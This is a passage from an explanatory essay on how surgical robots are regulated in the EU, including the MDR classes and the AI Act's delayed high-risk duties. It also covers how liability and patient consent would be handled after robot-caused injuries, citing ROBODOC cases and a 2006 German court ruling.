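Manufacturers can also use international standards to show that a robot is safe. The main one for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77 (2019), covers basic safety and essential performance. Lee and colleagues criticise the IEC's separate report on autonomy, discussed earlier, for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

A standard can specify how a stop button must behave, but it is much harder to write one for whether a surgeon will notice in time that they need to press it.

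### The CE mark

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers can generally certify class I devices themselves, but a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess devices in the higher classes.

None of the ten robots in Coste and colleagues' sample was in class III. All four teleoperated robots were in class IIb, and the six that share control with the surgeon ranged from class I to class IIb. The sample left out active robots such as TSolution One, so it doesn't show how notified bodies would class a robot that cuts by itself.

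The class also affects whether manufacturers have to publish a summary of a device's safety and clinical performance. The requirement covers only implants and class III devices, which leaves out most surgical robots. Published research doesn't make up for this, because only 6 of the 30 studies that the team examined took place at more than one centre.

### When will the EU's AI rules apply?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, including human oversight, checks on training data and tests of robustness. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

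The date for surgical robots is therefore 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the later date to product laws including the MDR. *Medizin-KI*, a German trade article, lists the makers of surgical robots among those affected.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will not cover every surgical robot. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains, and the product must need assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. TSolution One may fall outside the Act because it appears to contain no machine learning. A class I robot could be exempt from the high-risk duties because its manufacturer can usually certify it without a notified body.

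The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI qualifies only if its intended purpose, which the manufacturer determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only provides automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count.

This could produce the strange result that a network's classification depends on how its manufacturer describes it. STAR's neural network, which detects when the bowel has stopped moving, would probably be a safety component if its stated purpose were to prevent the needle from hitting moving tissue, but might not be if its stated purpose were to automate timing. A network that generates all of a robot's movements should be harder to exclude, because it could count as part of the regulated product. *Medizin-KI* reports that manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities still have to work out where the boundary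 is.

The AI Act will apply to robots already on sale before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If retraining a learned controller doesn't count as such a change, a robot sold in July 2028 could behave quite differently by 2030 without having to meet the Act's requirements.

Manufacturers object to complying with both the AI Act and the MDR. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry body wanted the AI requirements handled through the MDR alone. Some industrial AI won an exemption, but medical devices didn't. The European Commission can still remove duplicate duties where the MDR already gives equal protection, and Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027.

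### One injury, four possible defendants

A patient could sue over an injury like the one in South Korea, where ROBODOC cut through a thigh bone, probably because the surgeons had attached the motion monitor too close to the clamp.

The patient could claim *negligence*, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, or *product liability*. For product liability, the patient has to show that the device was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but in many legal systems doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The details differ between countries and, in the United States, between states.

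The patient could sue the surgeon for negligence, arguing that the surgeon put the monitor in the wrong place, but the manufacturer's guide gave no advice on where to put it. A surgeon who made the same mistake today would have less of an excuse, because Rhyu and colleagues have since published a recommended distance.

The hospital may be responsible for mistakes by the staff it employs, and it also has duties of its own. The FDA says hospitals should make sure surgeons are properly trained and credentialed for the particular model they use. If this hospital had let an untrained team operate the robot, or had ignored a maintenance warning, the patient could sue it even if the surgeon did nothing wrong.

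The patient's strongest claim would probably be against the manufacturer. The patient could argue that the design was defective because the monitor let the bone move several centimetres before the robot stopped, or that the guide should have warned surgeons that this could happen. The manufacturer would probably reply that the monitor worked as designed and that a surgeon was supervising. FDA clearance wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because a 510(k) decision establishes that a device is equivalent to another one, not that its design is free of defects.

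If another company wrote the software that detects movement, the patient would usually find it simpler to sue the robot's manufacturer, which could then try to recover any damages it pays from that company. A direct claim against the software company could depend on whether local law treats software as a product.

With any of these claims, the patient might not be able to prove what caused the hole, because nobody measured how far the bone moved during the Korean operation. A robot that recorded its own commands, the bone's position and the surgeon's actions would make the cause much easier to establish.

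With a learned controller, even a complete record might show that the network moved the tool to the wrong place but not why. Experts might also disagree about whether one bad movement makes the product defective. They could test the same software version on similar images to see how often it makes the mistake, but only if the manufacturer has kept that version.

### What surgeons must tell patients about a new robot

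A surgeon who makes no mistake during an operation can still be liable if the patient didn't have enough information to consent to it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) considered this question in a ROBODOC case decided on 13 June 2006.

BGH's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006) concerned a woman who received an artificial hip in 1995. A robot, ROBODOC, milled her thigh bone. The surgeon placed the implant accurately, but the operation injured her sciatic nerve and left her with impaired movement in her leg and foot. An expert explained that a surgeon can overstretch the nerve while fitting the new socket. ROBODOC did not mill the socket, so it may not have caused the injury.

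The court accepted that using ROBODOC wasn't negligent in itself. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and its known and suspected drawbacks against standard treatment. The court also found no fault with how the surgeon had operated.

On the patient's consent, however, the court held that the doctors should have told her explicitly that the method might carry risks nobody yet knew about. Telling her that it was new wasn't enough. With a standard treatment, doctors don't have to mention that unknown complications are always possible, because this would only confuse and worry patients. But ROBODOC was still new in 1995, and this hospital had used it only since the previous year.

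She still lost, because she had accepted the risk of the injury she suffered. Two doctors had warned her about nerve damage before the operation, although they were describing the conventional method. The court ruled that she therefore couldn't claim compensation for their failure to mention other, unknown risks.

The result might have been different if, for example, the robot had damaged a patient's hip muscle in a way that nobody had mentioned because doctors didn't yet recognise the risk. The missing warning would then have been directly relevant.

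The patient also argued that the doctors should have told her that longer operations increase the risk of nerve damage. The court said doctors don't have to pass on mere guesses, but may have to mention suspicions about a new method once they are substantial enough to matter to the patient's decision. In 1995 no representative studies had compared the two methods. The study that found more nerve damage with ROBODOC dates from 2003.

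The same reasoning would apply to a robot that sews or clips tissue by itself. German doctors would have to tell patients that conventional surgery is available and that the robot may have unknown risks. A CE mark wouldn't remove this duty. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), a German legal article, points out that the mark shows only that a company may sell a device, not that treatment with it has become standard. Khanna and colleagues also want surgeons to explain what the robot can do and how much a person will be involved.

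### Should the supervising surgeon stay responsible?

There are good reasons to keep the surgeon responsible. The surgeon chooses whether to use the robot on a particular patient, approves the plan and can usually stop the machine. Responsibility gives the surgeon a reason to do these things carefully. It also gives the patient one person to hold to account, instead of several companies that blame one another.

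Lee and colleagues think this arrangement may be adequate for current robots, because a surgeon reviews what the robot will do before it acts. They doubt it will be enough for robots with more autonomy.

The main objection to holding the surgeon responsible is that the surgeon may be unable to prevent the injury, for example when a needle moves too fast to stop or the display doesn't show a registration error. A surgeon who approves a plan accepts the information on the screen, but that information may be wrong.

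Making surgeons pay could also weaken the incentive to fix a faulty robot. Suppose a software fault injures 1 in 2,000 patients, at an average cost of €100,000. Over 20,000 operations, it would injure ten people and cost €1 million. A manufacturer that had to pay for those injuries would save money by fixing the fault for €400,000. If ten surgeons or their insurers pay instead, each sees only one accident, and none of them can repair the software. The manufacturer might still fix it to protect its reputation, but would have less financial reason to do so.

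On the other hand, making the manufacturer pay for every injury would give surgeons less reason to be careful. A company can't stop a surgeon from choosing an unsuitable patient or ignoring a visible error.

The fairest way to divide liability would be by what each party controls. The surgeon would be liable for choosing the patient, approving the plan and missing any error that a competent supervisor should have noticed in time. The hospital would be liable for training and staffing, and the manufacturer for faults that the surgeon couldn't have detected or stopped. Courts would then need to know what the surgeon could see and how long they had to react, so robots would have to record what was on the display as well as what the tool did.
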